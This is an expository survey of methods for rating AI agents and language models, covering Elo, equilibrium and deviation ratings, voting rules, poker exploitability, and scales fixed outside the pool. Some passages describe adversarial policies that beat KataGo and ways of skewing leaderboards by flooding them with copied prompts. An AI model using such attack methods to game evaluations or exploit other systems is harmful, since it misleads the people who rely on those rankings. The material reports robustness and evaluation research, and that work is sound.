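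Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, and the multidimensional version in none. The comparison slightly favours the multidimensional version, because eight programs have only 28 pairings, and three numbers per program will nearly always fit a table that small better than one. The multidimensional version also does not solve the clone problem, because the ordinary rating r is still an average over the pool, and adding a second Rock would still raise Paper's rating.

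### α-Rank

In 2019 Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues proposed α-Rank, which rates strategies by a kind of simulated evolution. As Marris, Liu and colleagues describe it in *Deviation Ratings* (2025), a random process moves from strategy to strategy, and each strategy's rating is its long-run share of the probability.

In a simplified version, the process starts at some strategy, then repeatedly picks one of the others at random and switches to it if it beats the current one. With one Rock, one Paper and one Scissors, the process goes round the cycle and spends a third of its time at each. With two Rocks, it leaves Scissors twice as fast as it leaves any other strategy, because two of the three possible picks beat Scissors and only one beats each of the others. Paper's share of the time rises to 40%, Scissors' share falls to 20%, and the two Rocks have 20% each.

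So α-Rank is not clone-invariant, at least in this form. Its advantage is that the process settles into a single long-run distribution, even with more than two players, so users don't have to choose between equilibria. The parameter α controls how strongly the process favours winning strategies, and the shares above apply when α is very large.

### Rating language models in a game for three

On Chatbot Arena, anyone can submit any prompt, as often as they like. If many users send similar coding questions, those questions dominate the average. The prompts therefore matter as much as the pool of models, and *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) includes them as a third player.

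In their game, a "king" and a "rebel" each choose a model, and a prompt player chooses the question. The king scores between −1 and 1, depending on whose answer is better, and the rebel gets the negative of that score. If the rebel picks the same model as the king, it scores −1, which stops both from settling on one favourite. The prompt player's score is the size of the difference in quality between the answers, so it does best with prompts that separate the models. A model's rating is how much the king's payoff changes if the king switches from its equilibrium strategy to that model while the other players keep to theirs. Ratings are therefore zero or negative, and the best models are close to zero.

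This game is no longer two-player and zero-sum, so equilibria are much harder to compute and to choose between. In Liu and colleagues' example of driving, everyone keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone keeping right. Their procedure starts with players who choose at random and gradually makes them more sensitive to payoffs, following the solution until it reaches an equilibrium.

Even the random start depends on clones. With options A and B, each has a probability of one half, but if B is entered three times, its copies have a combined probability of three quarters. Liu and colleagues correct this by replacing ordinary entropy with "affinity entropy", which accounts for how similar strategies are. They compare two strategies' scores across all the other players' choices and rate their similarity from 0 to 1, where 1 means they are clones. The three copies of B then count as one,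 so A and B each start at one half again.

They also use a looser kind of solution, the coarse correlated equilibrium, which is much easier to compute. A coordinator draws a combination of choices, one for each player, from a known distribution. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player would do better on average by ignoring the coordinator and always making the same choice.

Liu and colleagues applied both versions to 17 language models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. On the original prompts, the new rankings were close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving by one or two places. They then added copies of prompts on which the top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, did badly. Its Elo rank had dropped sharply after 250 copies, while its equilibrium rank was still first after 500. The rankings did change when they used ordinary entropy to choose the equilibrium, so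 the stability depended on the clone-proof selection.

A model judging its own answers may well favour them, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the ranking as objective. The copied prompts have the same effect whether or not the judge was right. Their analysis of the ratings also suggests that near-clones occur in practice, since each of the three leading models gained most from comparisons with other models in its own family.

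They also simulated developers who release whatever model would get the highest rating. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialised in the skills most common among the prompts. Adding prompts chosen for how well they separated the average pair of models made this worse. Under equilibrium ratings, the models kept improving across different skills, because once the leading models were alike in one skill, prompts about another became more valuable. The simulated skills were made up, but Balduzzi and colleagues had raised a similar worry about training methods that use Elo to decide which agents to keep.

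### Deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues avoid choosing an equilibrium altogether. They note that different equilibria can give the same ratings, so it is enough to pin down the ratings. For a probability distribution over combinations of choices, they compute how much a player would gain on average by always playing strategy s instead of following the distribution:

gain of s = average of (payoff from s against the others' choices − payoff from following the distribution)

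The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Find the distribution that makes the largest gain of any strategy as small as possible.
2. Give that gain, as a rating, to the strategies that cannot go any lower, and fix it.
3. Repeat with the remaining strategies until all of them have ratings.

Each round solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and fixes at least one rating, so there can't be more rounds than strategies. A clone only adds a condition that is already there, so it can't change the result. With two Rocks, all four strategies get a rating of 0 in the first round.

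The ratings always exist and are unique. A strategy that does at least as well as another against every combination of opponents never gets a lower rating. Adding a strategy that mixes existing ones at random leaves the other ratings unchanged. In two-player zero-sum games, the method gives the same result as Nash averaging, apart from a constant.

Marris and colleagues tested deviation ratings on LiveBench, a benchmark that scores language models on 18 tasks. They used the scores to build a three-player game in which two players choose models and the third chooses a task that separates them. Plain averages and Elo produced nearly identical ratings, but deviation ratings put four models in a tie for first place: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each had its own strengths. For example, Claude did well at generating code, Gemini at summarising, and GPT-4o at the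 word puzzle Connections.

The method needs a result for every model on every task. Marris and colleagues could not use Chatbot Arena's votes, because only two models answer each prompt. Liu and colleagues filled their table with more than half a million judgements by a language model. A Bradley-Terry fit can work with far fewer results, as Game Arena's scheduler shows.

### Ranking by vote

Another group of methods comes from the theory of elections. Each task or match counts as a vote for one agent over another, and a voting rule combines the votes into a ranking. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* calls this Voting-as-Evaluation. The votes don't need a common scale, so it doesn't matter if one game awards millions of points and another only ten.

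Clones can change the ranking under Copeland's method, but they don't affect Ranked Pairs or maximal lotteries. Copeland's method gives an agent one point for every opponent it beats in a majority of their comparisons and half a point for every tie. With two Rocks, Paper gets 2 points, each Rock 1.5 and Scissors 1, the same order as the plain average. Ranked Pairs accepts results in order from the most one-sided to the least, skipping any that would complete a cycle. Maximal lotteries use the two managers again, with the margin of votes as the payoff, so the two Rocks share a third of the weight.

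But this applies only to copies of agents. Liu and colleagues point out that copies of voters still count, as they should in an election. On Chatbot Arena the prompts are the voters, so someone who submits the same prompt a thousand times gets a thousand votes.

Soft Condorcet Optimization produces ratings instead of only an order. It starts from the Kendall-tau distance, the number of pairs that two rankings place in opposite orders. This distance changes in jumps, so the method replaces it with a smooth curve and adjusts the ratings step by step to minimize disagreement with the votes. If one agent beats every other in direct comparison (a "Condorcet winner"), the best solution ranks it first.

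Elo does not always give the highest rating to an agent that beats every other agent. Suppose three agents play 100 games per pair. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, and B beats C by 99 to 1. A has won both its matches, but Elo puts B first because B has won 148 games in total and A has won only 102. A voting rule that ignores the size of each win puts A first. The better ranking depends on whether the evaluator cares about beating each opponent or about winning as many games as possible.

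### How Game Arena rates Werewolf

Elo has a further problem with Werewolf, an eight-player team game. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with two werewolves, a Seer who can discover one player's role each night, a Doctor who can protect one player, and four ordinary villagers. In 500 games in which one model played all eight seats, the villagers' side won 56.7%. A model's raw win rate therefore depends on the roles it happened to get.

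The ratings come from another three-player game. Two players each choose a model, and the third chooses a role. The first player's payoff is their model's win rate in that role minus the second player's model's win rate. The second player's payoff is the negative of this difference, and the third's is its absolute value, so roles in which the models clearly differ get more weight. Before solving the game, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues replace each difference in win rates with the probability that one model is really better than the other in that role, which stops a role with few or noisy results from dominating. They then find the correlated equilibrium with the greatest entropy and rate each model by its average result over pairs of rival and role drawn from that equilibrium.

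The table compares these ratings with Elo ratings fitted to the same 31,472 games.

| Model | Equilibrium rating | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% | 124 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% | 50 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | 39 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | 0 |

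The order is the same, and Copeland's method and Ranked Pairs also produce it, as expected when the full data contain no cycles. The equilibrium method's practical benefit here is that it breaks down a model's rating by role. For example, playing the Seer lowered the ratings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, perhaps because they couldn't share what they knew without drawing suspicion.

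But the method may not be clone-proof. Marris et al. and Liu et al. both show that using ordinary entropy to choose a coarse correlated equilibrium can let clones change the ratings. Game Arena's method uses a slightly stricter equilibrium, but the same reasoning seems to apply. If so, adding a ninth model almost identical to one of the eight could still shift the Werewolf ratings. Game Arena's combined list is not designed to be clone-invariant.

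### Choice, noise and ties

Critics can fairly say that these methods replace an arbitrary choice of pool with an arbitrary choice of equilibrium. The game with 17 language models has at least 128 equilibria. The three leading models have different ratings under the Nash version but tie under the coarse correlated version. Liu and colleagues reply that their procedure fixes the choice in advance and picks the equilibrium that is safest for players who are unsure what the others will do. Deviation ratings remove the choice between equilibria, but only because Marris and colleagues decided to make the largest gain from deviating as small as possible. Still, anyone can inspect these rules, whereas nobody sets a rule for which companies enter which models.

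Noise is a more serious problem for Nash averaging. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three agents, in which the first beats the second about 82% of the time and the second beats the third about as often. If the first agent wins 49.5% of its games against the third, the three form a cycle and all get a rating of 0. If it wins 50.5%, it gets all the weight, and the second agent's rating drops to −1.5, equivalent to about 260 Elo points. Forty games per pair, the number used in Game Arena's chess, are too few to tell these two cases apart.

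Balduzzi and colleagues admit that this guarantee of stability is "quite weak". A small error in the data can't make the equilibrium mixture much easier to beat, but it can change the ratings a lot. They mention a smoother alternative, but it is not clone-invariant. The adjustment for uncertainty in the Werewolf ratings is another partial remedy.

Real clones are also rarely exact. Liu and colleagues found that near-copies of prompts changed their rankings only gradually. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) uses a method that accounts for degrees of similarity. It links every two items closer than some distance, computes weights from the resulting network, and averages these weights over many distances. Very similar items share their weight, and less similar items share less of it. Someone still has to decide how to measure distance and the largest distance that should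 count.

The ratings are also hard to interpret. An Elo lead converts into an expected score, but no formula converts a Werewolf rating of −1.12% into a chance of beating a particular opponent. The ratings can also hide large differences. In the example where A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, Nash averaging gives all the weight to A, so B and C both get a rating of −0.04, even though B beats C in 99 games out of 100. Marris and colleagues defend ties at the top because ranking several models that are each best at something requires a further assumption about which tasks matter. That seems right for the LiveBench leaders, but it is a weak justification for the tie between B and C.

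### Elo as a baseline

To be useful in practice, these methods need to beat Elo on realistic data. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared them with Elo in a setting where results arrive one at a time. In each round, an algorithm chooses a task and two agents, receives a noisy score for each agent, and produces a new ranking. Lanctot and Larson have both worked on voting-based evaluation, so they had no obvious reason to favour Elo.

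The first test used eight simulated agents and 50 simulated tasks. Each simulation has a true order of the agents, and each task's order differs from it at random. The second test used real scores from eight agents on 57 Atari games. The table gives the average error over 10,000 rounds, where 0 is perfect. For all eight agents, the error is the share of pairs in the wrong order.

| Method | Simulation, all eight | Atari, top three | Atari, all eight |
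|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.002 | 0.242 | 0.260 |
| Elo (Bradley-Terry fit) | 0.006 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Nash averaging | 0.088 | 0.241 | 0.106 |

Average scores did best in the simulation and worst on Atari, where scoring varies so much between games that averages are misleading even after rescaling. Elo did well in both. On Atari, its error was about 1.7 times that of Soft Condorcet Optimization for the top three and 1.3 times for the full ranking. Nash averaging did badly throughout. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that Elo is consistently reliable in practice, despite its known theoretical failures.

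Defenders of equilibrium methods can fairly object to the study's comparison. Atari has no true order of agents, so the study used the order that disagrees least with the 57 separate rankings, counting every game equally. Soft Condorcet Optimization has an advantage because it minimises a smooth version of nearly the same quantity. Nash averaging has a different aim, since its second player looks for the tasks with the lowest scores. In 15 of the 57 games, the order of the agents is far from the reference order, and an equilibrium that gives most of its weight to some of those games will match the reference poorly. Marris and colleagues had already called this adversarial use of tasks unsatisfying, and designed their game so that the third player looks for tasks that separate the models rather than hard ones. The study's main comparisons did not include deviation ratings or the equilibrium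 ratings of Liu and colleagues.

The simulated tasks also scatter at random around the true order, and nobody has filled the set with copies, so a plain average over tasks should work, and it did. This is compatible with the study by Liu and colleagues, where prompts were copied and Elo failed. Elo is a sensible default if the organisers control the entries and choose a balanced set of tasks, but it is risky if anyone can add agents or prompts and has a reason to do so. How much this matters in ordinary use also depends on how far real games depart from a single order of strength.

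Clone invariance doesn't correct for opponents missing from the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues say that Nash averaging is only as good as its data. If a pool contains Rock and Paper but no Scissors, the equilibrium puts all its weight on Paper. Paper then gets a rating of 0 and Rock gets −1, however many copies of each there are. Adding a single Scissors player would make all three ratings equal.

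## The case for judging agents by their worst opponent

If a pool lacks Scissors, the obvious remedy is to build it. Some researchers, many of them from computer poker, therefore judge an agent by its exploitability, which measures how badly it does against the opponent that does best against it.

Low exploitability guarantees that an agent won't lose by much on average to any opponent, including those nobody has written yet. If an agent's exploitability is 5 chips a game, no opponent can beat it by more than 5 chips a game on average over both seats. A tournament can't offer this guarantee. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, add that a tournament always produces a winner, but it isn't clear what winning means when the results are noisy or contain cycles.

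### Computing a best response

Once an agent's strategy is fixed, finding the best reply to it is a planning problem for one player. Suppose a poker program holds either the winning hand or a worthless one, with equal probability. The pot contains 2 chips, and the program may bet 1 more. It always bets, whichever hand it holds. An opponent who calls risks 1 chip to win 3, and half the bets are bluffs, so calling gains 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 chip on average. Folding gains nothing, so the best response is to call.

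If the program bluffs with one worthless hand in five, a bet is a bluff one time in six. Calling then loses a third of a chip on average, so the opponent's best response is to fold. If the program bluffs with one worthless hand in three, calling and folding are both worth 0, and the opponent gains nothing from knowing the program's strategy.

The full calculation does this for every decision in the game, working back from the end. It chooses the most valuable action at each of the opponent's decisions and averages over what the program or the cards may do everywhere else. This is difficult for large games. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes, has about 9 × 10^17 game states. Johanson and colleagues estimated that visiting each state once would take ten years at three billion states per second.

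Johanson and colleagues avoided most of that work by following only what both players can see. A player may hold any of up to 1,326 pairs of private cards, but the program's behaviour can't depend on which pair its opponent has. They therefore had to look up the probabilities of the program's actions only once instead of 1,326 times, which by their estimate made the calculation about 110 times faster. With this and other shortcuts, they measured more than three dozen strategies in ten years of processor time, spread over many machines.

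### Limit hold'em

Once poker researchers could measure exploitability, they had a target. In January 2015 a group at the University of Alberta announced in *Science* that it had essentially solved two-player limit hold'em. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of that article, describes how the group's program, Cepheus, learned by playing against itself and shifting towards actions that would have done better. The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 machines.

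Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). Its game, heads-up limit hold'em poker, is called "essentially" solved because this margin is so small that a lifetime of play might not reveal it. An opponent who used the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play some 61 million hands and still have about a 1 in 20 chance of being behind through bad luck.

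Cepheus also made it possible to compare how much the older programs lost to a nearly perfect player with how much they lost to the opponent built to beat them. Both losses are measured in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to best response |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 10.8 | 135 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106 |
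| CFR-BR (2012) | 9.2 | 37 |

The losses to Cepheus in the first column would look respectable on any rating list. Even the best fifth of the people who played Cepheus on its website lost 87. But the exploitability figures in the second column are up to 23 times larger, and they rank the programs differently. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris 2008 against Cepheus but was nearly twice as exploitable. CFR-BR was about a third as exploitable as Hyperborean 2011, although their losses to Cepheus are too close to tell apart.

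### Lower bounds for larger games

No-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, has around 10^160 decision points, too many for anyone to compute an exact best response to an agent. Researchers can still look for an opponent that does well against the agent. No opponent can win more than the best response would, so whatever this opponent wins is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

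*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) presents a simple opponent of this kind, called local best response. It has access to the tested program's strategy and uses it to update the probability of each hand the program might hold. Planning only its next action, it then calculates what folding, calling and each of several bets would earn if nobody bet again afterwards, and chooses the most profitable option.

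They tested the method on Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, on an older version of Hyperborean, and on a program that distinguishes every hand but considers only a few bet sizes. The winner's team couldn't take part before the deadline. The table shows the method's winnings, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, under different restrictions on when and how much it may bet.

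| Program | Few bet sizes, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2014 | 3,852 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,597 | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| Program that distinguishes every hand | −536 | 1,607 | 2,403 |

Against their worst opponent, all three competition programs would lose at least four times the 750 that a player loses by folding every hand. In the competition, Slumbot lost to the winner by only 12. Most of the weakness came from treating similar hands as identical, a simplification the programs used to make the game small enough to solve.

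The table also shows how much a lower bound depends on the search. Against Slumbot, the same method wins about five times as much if it waits for the last two rounds before betting, because it bets too greedily early in a hand.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, replaced the poker rules of thumb with learning, so the method works in almost any two-player zero-sum game. They hold the agent fixed and train a neural network, combined with a search through possible moves, to beat it. In two small games where they could compute the exact answer, the trained opponent found between 86% and 97% of the possible winnings. The method took 150 seconds, whereas the exact calculation takes 30 millionths of a second, so it is useful only when exact calculation is infeasible.

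### One tournament, two winners

The rules of the Annual Computer Poker Competition reflected the disagreement over whether to judge agents by their worst opponent. The first event held one tournament for the ability to beat any opponent head-to-head and another for the ability to win more money from weaker opponents, according to Littman and Zinkevich's *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*. Hyperborean won both. In 2007, AAAI, the artificial intelligence association that hosted the competition, announced that it would judge programs by one of these abilities or both.

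Later competitions could apply both rules to the same matches. Under "total bankroll", the program with the highest average winnings comes first. Under "instant runoff", the organisers remove the program with the lowest average, recalculate the averages without it, and repeat until one program is left. The no-limit results in *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008) show how much the choice of rule can matter. Each row gives a program's average winnings per hand, in small bets.

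| | Tartanian2 | BluffBot | Hyperborean | Ballarat | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tartanian2 | – | −0.61 | −0.63 | 5.37 | 1.38 |
| BluffBot | 0.61 | – | −0.11 | 2.57 | 1.02 |
| Hyperborean | 0.63 | 0.11 | – | 2.13 | 0.95 |
| Ballarat | −5.37 | −2.57 | −2.13 | – | −3.36 |

Tartanian2 has the highest average because it won more than twice as much from Ballarat as any other agent. Once Ballarat is eliminated, Tartanian2's average falls to −0.62 and it is eliminated next. Hyperborean then beats BluffBot, so the runoff reverses the bankroll ranking of the top three.

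In that year's limit event, GS4-Beta won the most chips although it lost to four of its eight opponents, while one version of Hyperborean beat all eight and came third on chips. IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, written by a member of the Hyperborean team, reports a similar result at no-limit in 2012. Little.Rock won the bankroll by taking more from weak entrants, but Hyperborean lost no head-to-head match and won the runoff. In 2017 Intermission won both the bankroll and the runoff. Waugh (2017), in *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*, reports that PokerBot5 finished so close behind it on bankroll that the difference could have been luck, but came fifth in the runoff.

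The runoff is closer to a worst-case test because it discards results against weak opponents. But it still tests agents only against programs that someone entered. Slumbot finished ahead of Act1 in the 2016 runoff and beat it head-to-head, yet local best response won more from Slumbot than from Act1.

### Scoring both at once

A benchmark built on rock-paper-scissors is designed to reward both abilities. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) collected 43 programs, or bots, from two competitions held in the early 2000s. Some are deliberately poor, such as one that always plays rock. Others are designed to detect patterns in the opponent's moves while hiding their own. A match lasts 1,000 throws, so the result lies between −1,000 and 1,000.

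An agent's first score is its average result against the 43 bots. The second is its average loss to the bot that does best against it, which is a proxy for exploitability. The combined score is the first minus the second.

| Agent | Average result | Loss to worst bot | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
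| Chinchilla 70B | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Regret-minimising learner | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| PhasenBott | 232.3 | 111.7 | 120.5 |
| Random play | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| Always rock | −610.2 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.2 |

Greenberg and Iocaine Powder won the two original competitions. PopRL is a learning program that trained against all 43 bots and a copy of itself, so that it would learn to exploit others without becoming predictable. Chinchilla, a language model, had no training for the task. The researchers gave it the history of the match, asked it to predict the opponent's next move, and played the move that would beat the predicted one.

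PhasenBott would rank well on average results alone, but one of the other bots beats it by 112 points a match. Random play has a true exploitability of zero, but on average it wins nothing against any bot, even the one that always plays rock. Its estimated exploitability of 9.3 is noise, since picking the largest of many noisy results biases the estimate upward.

The equal weighting is a choice, and Lanctot and colleagues say other settings may call for different weights. The choice affects part of the ranking, since counting exploitability a quarter more heavily would put Chinchilla behind the regret-minimising learner, which adjusts its play towards whatever would have worked best so far.

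The pool also limits the second score. When the researchers trained learning programs specifically to beat each bot, the average loss rose from 316 to 420, so the 43 bots had exposed about three quarters of the weakness that a dedicated opponent could. Opponents from outside the pool lower the first score too. A learner could earn 220 a match when it trained on every bot, but only 120 to 130 against ten bots held back from its training.

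### Beating a superhuman Go program

Timbers and colleagues had some early evidence that weaknesses may not be hard to find even in an AI that plays a game far better than people. They trained an opponent for their own copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, and the opponent learned to win most of its Go games. But it won by exploiting how computer Go counts the final position, and human players would have scored the games as wins for AlphaZero.

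In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Their adversary could place stones or pass like any other player. During training it could run KataGo's neural network on any position, but it couldn't read the network's weights.

KataGo had learned from games against itself, while the adversary learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it. An untrained network would lose every game, so the adversary started against an old, weaker version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one, or one that searched more, whenever it was winning often enough.

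The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, when KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Its training used 20.4 days of computing on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Like the opponent that Timbers and colleagues trained, it relied on the scoring rules for computer Go, in its case by getting KataGo to pass too early.

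Wang and colleagues closed that loophole and trained again. The second adversary wins through ordinary captures, by leading KataGo to misjudge a large ring of KataGo's own stones. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the adversary still won 1,007 of 1,052 games. It also won 72% of games against the unpatched version, even when that version examined ten million positions per move. The whole attack used less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

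Amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. Yet an Elo rating fitted only to its games against KataGo, one of the strongest players in the world, would put it about 600 points above KataGo, because it wins 97% of those games. A rating fitted to its games against amateurs would put it below them, so no single rating can fit both sets of results.

Human experts learned the adversary's approach by studying its games, then used it to beat KataGo and several other superhuman programs consistently, without a computer's help. The adversary also beat Go programs it had never trained against. So Wang and colleagues had found a weakness that several strong programs share, even though they had trained the adversary against only one program's network.

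### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08% of its practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from hand-made examples of the dangerous positions. The resulting version never lost to the original adversary. But after further training, which used 8% as much compute as the defence, that adversary won 92% of games. A version of KataGo from May 2024 had seen more such positions, yet a new adversary won 56% of games against it when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary found a different kind of mistake.

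One defence was to train KataGo and an adversary in turn. KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, then the adversary trained until it could beat the new KataGo, and this cycle ran nine times. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had trained against, but it was still vulnerable to new ones, including an adversary trained separately from the series.

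| Program attacked | Positions per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 KataGo, first adversary | no search | 99.9% | 0.13% |
| 2022 KataGo, second adversary | 4,096 | 97% | under 14% |
| December 2023 KataGo, new kind of attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| After nine rounds, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds, separate adversary | 512 | 81% | under 5% |

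For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might have trouble with a ring that stretches across the board. A vision transformer doesn't have this restriction, but the same class of attack beat the new program too. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the weakness comes from self-play training, in which a program meets only an opponent that shares its blind spots.

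The defences reduced the attackers' win rate at heavy search from nearly 100% to about half, and the attacks that still worked there took more resources. But a superhuman program that had practised against the trap in thousands of games did not learn the general idea, whereas beginners can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation.

### What the worst case leaves out

A defender of ratings can answer that hardly anyone plays like this, which is a good reply as long as opponents don't choose their strategy to beat a particular program. If one opponent in a thousand knows a sure way to beat KataGo, KataGo loses about one extra game in a thousand, and its rating should hardly change. The reply fails once opponents have a reason to target a program, because a fixed program has the same weakness against everyone and the method for exploiting it spreads. The human experts were able to use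 the method after studying some games, without a cluster of processors.

Exploitability also doesn't measure how well an agent takes advantage of weaker players. Equilibrium play is safe, but it doesn't adapt to the opponent. In a small poker game, Timbers and colleagues matched a nearly unexploitable program against a badly flawed one, and the stronger program won only 30% of what a best response would have won. Johanson and colleagues found that better worst-case play doesn't reliably win limit hold'em tournaments either. An agent could be impossible to exploit and still mediocre, like a player who chooses at random in rock-paper-scissors, so exploitability alone is a poor measure of general capability.

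In chess and Go, a grandmaster-level program with one losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues propose considering how hard the winning strategy is to learn. Their Go results fit this proposal, since the trained opponent took much longer to find an exploit when AlphaZero searched more. One of Tseng and colleagues' three definitions of robustness is the compute needed to train a successful adversary. These measures restore a scale with more than two values, but the score then depends on the attacker's method, and a better method can suddenly lower it.

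That dependence matters most when an attack fails. Local best response lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the poker program that distinguished every hand. A full best response limited to the same few bet sizes would have won 90 thousandths. In chess, the method of Timbers and colleagues beat an early version of their AlphaZero copy but found no weakness in later ones, probably because it never won a game against them and so had no wins to learn from. The later versions were not especially strong, since the finished program, using its full search, could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5.

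## The case for scales fixed outside the pool

An opponent like Stockfish at level 5 has the advantage of staying the same, whereas a pool of rivals or a trained attacker can improve. Some researchers want to base capability scores on fixed reference points like this, which Elo's scale lacks. For games and other tasks, the main candidates are perfect play, a strong engine's evaluation of each move, opponents or people of known strength, and the difficulty of a set of tasks.

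### Perfect play as zero

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. A program called MoHex plays the game perfectly on boards up to 9×9. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) fixed MoHex's rating at 0, so every other rating shows how far an agent is below perfect play.

Jones trained about 200 neural networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Each pair of snapshots played 1,024 games, with each snapshot playing each side in half of them. The best snapshots were also competitive with MoHex over 128 games.

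On each board, extra training at first makes little difference. Then the best rating rises by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, until it levels off at 0. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones summarizes the slope by saying that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. The fitted slope implies a slightly higher chance of 70%, since doubling compute adds 500 × log10(2), or about 150 points.

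Jones could fit one formula to all seven board sizes because a rating of 0 means the same thing on every board, and fits to the small boards predicted the results on larger ones. If each size had had a separate pool with an arbitrary zero, the ratings could not have been compared across sizes.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, looked for the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They express the result in Bradley-Terry strengths:

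strength ∝ (training compute)^a

The exponent a is the Elo slope divided by 400. It was 0.55 in both Connect Four and Pentago, compared with about 1.3 for Jones's Hex agents. An agent with twice its opponent's compute therefore has a 59% chance of winning in those two games, and about 70% in Hex. Neumann and Gros can't explain the difference, which might come from the games or the network design. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) extends the power laws to Oware and checkers. The power laws seem fairly general, but a rating point doesn't represent the same amount of compute in every game.

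A perfect opponent also helps to interpret a plateau. When ratings stop rising, the agents may have reached the limit of the training method, or there may be nothing left to learn. Neumann and Gros found that their largest Connect Four agents were within 10 points of a program that solves the game, so those agents had reached the top of the scale. For Pentago they had only a near-perfect opponent. It took its moves in the opening part of the game from a 4-terabyte database of optimal moves, then used their best agent with ten times the usual search.

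However, perfect play fixes only the zero of the scale. The gaps between Jones's agents still come from games within the pool, so in principle they depend on which snapshots took part. Neumann and Gros also computed ratings from games against the solver alone. These ratings don't depend on the pool, but they scatter more because they come from results against a single opponent.

The larger problem is that few games have a known perfect player. Cepheus comes close in limit hold'em, but chess and Go have nothing similar, and even in Hex perfect play is guaranteed only on boards up to 9×9.

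### An engine as judge

Where perfect play is unknown, a player much stronger than the ones being tested may be a good enough standard. The computer scientists Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth used this idea in 2011 to give chess players "intrinsic ratings", which depend on their moves instead of their results. An engine scores the possible moves in each position, measured in pawns. If the best move is worth 0.3 and the player chooses one worth −0.2, the error is half a pawn.

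Regan and Haworth summarise a player's choices with two numbers, sensitivity (how well the player notices small differences between moves) and consistency (how reliably the player avoids large mistakes). They fitted both numbers to the games of players with known Elo ratings, which lets them convert any sufficiently large set of moves into a rating. They found little or no rating inflation between 1976 and 2009, meaning players with a given rating chose moves of about the same quality throughout.

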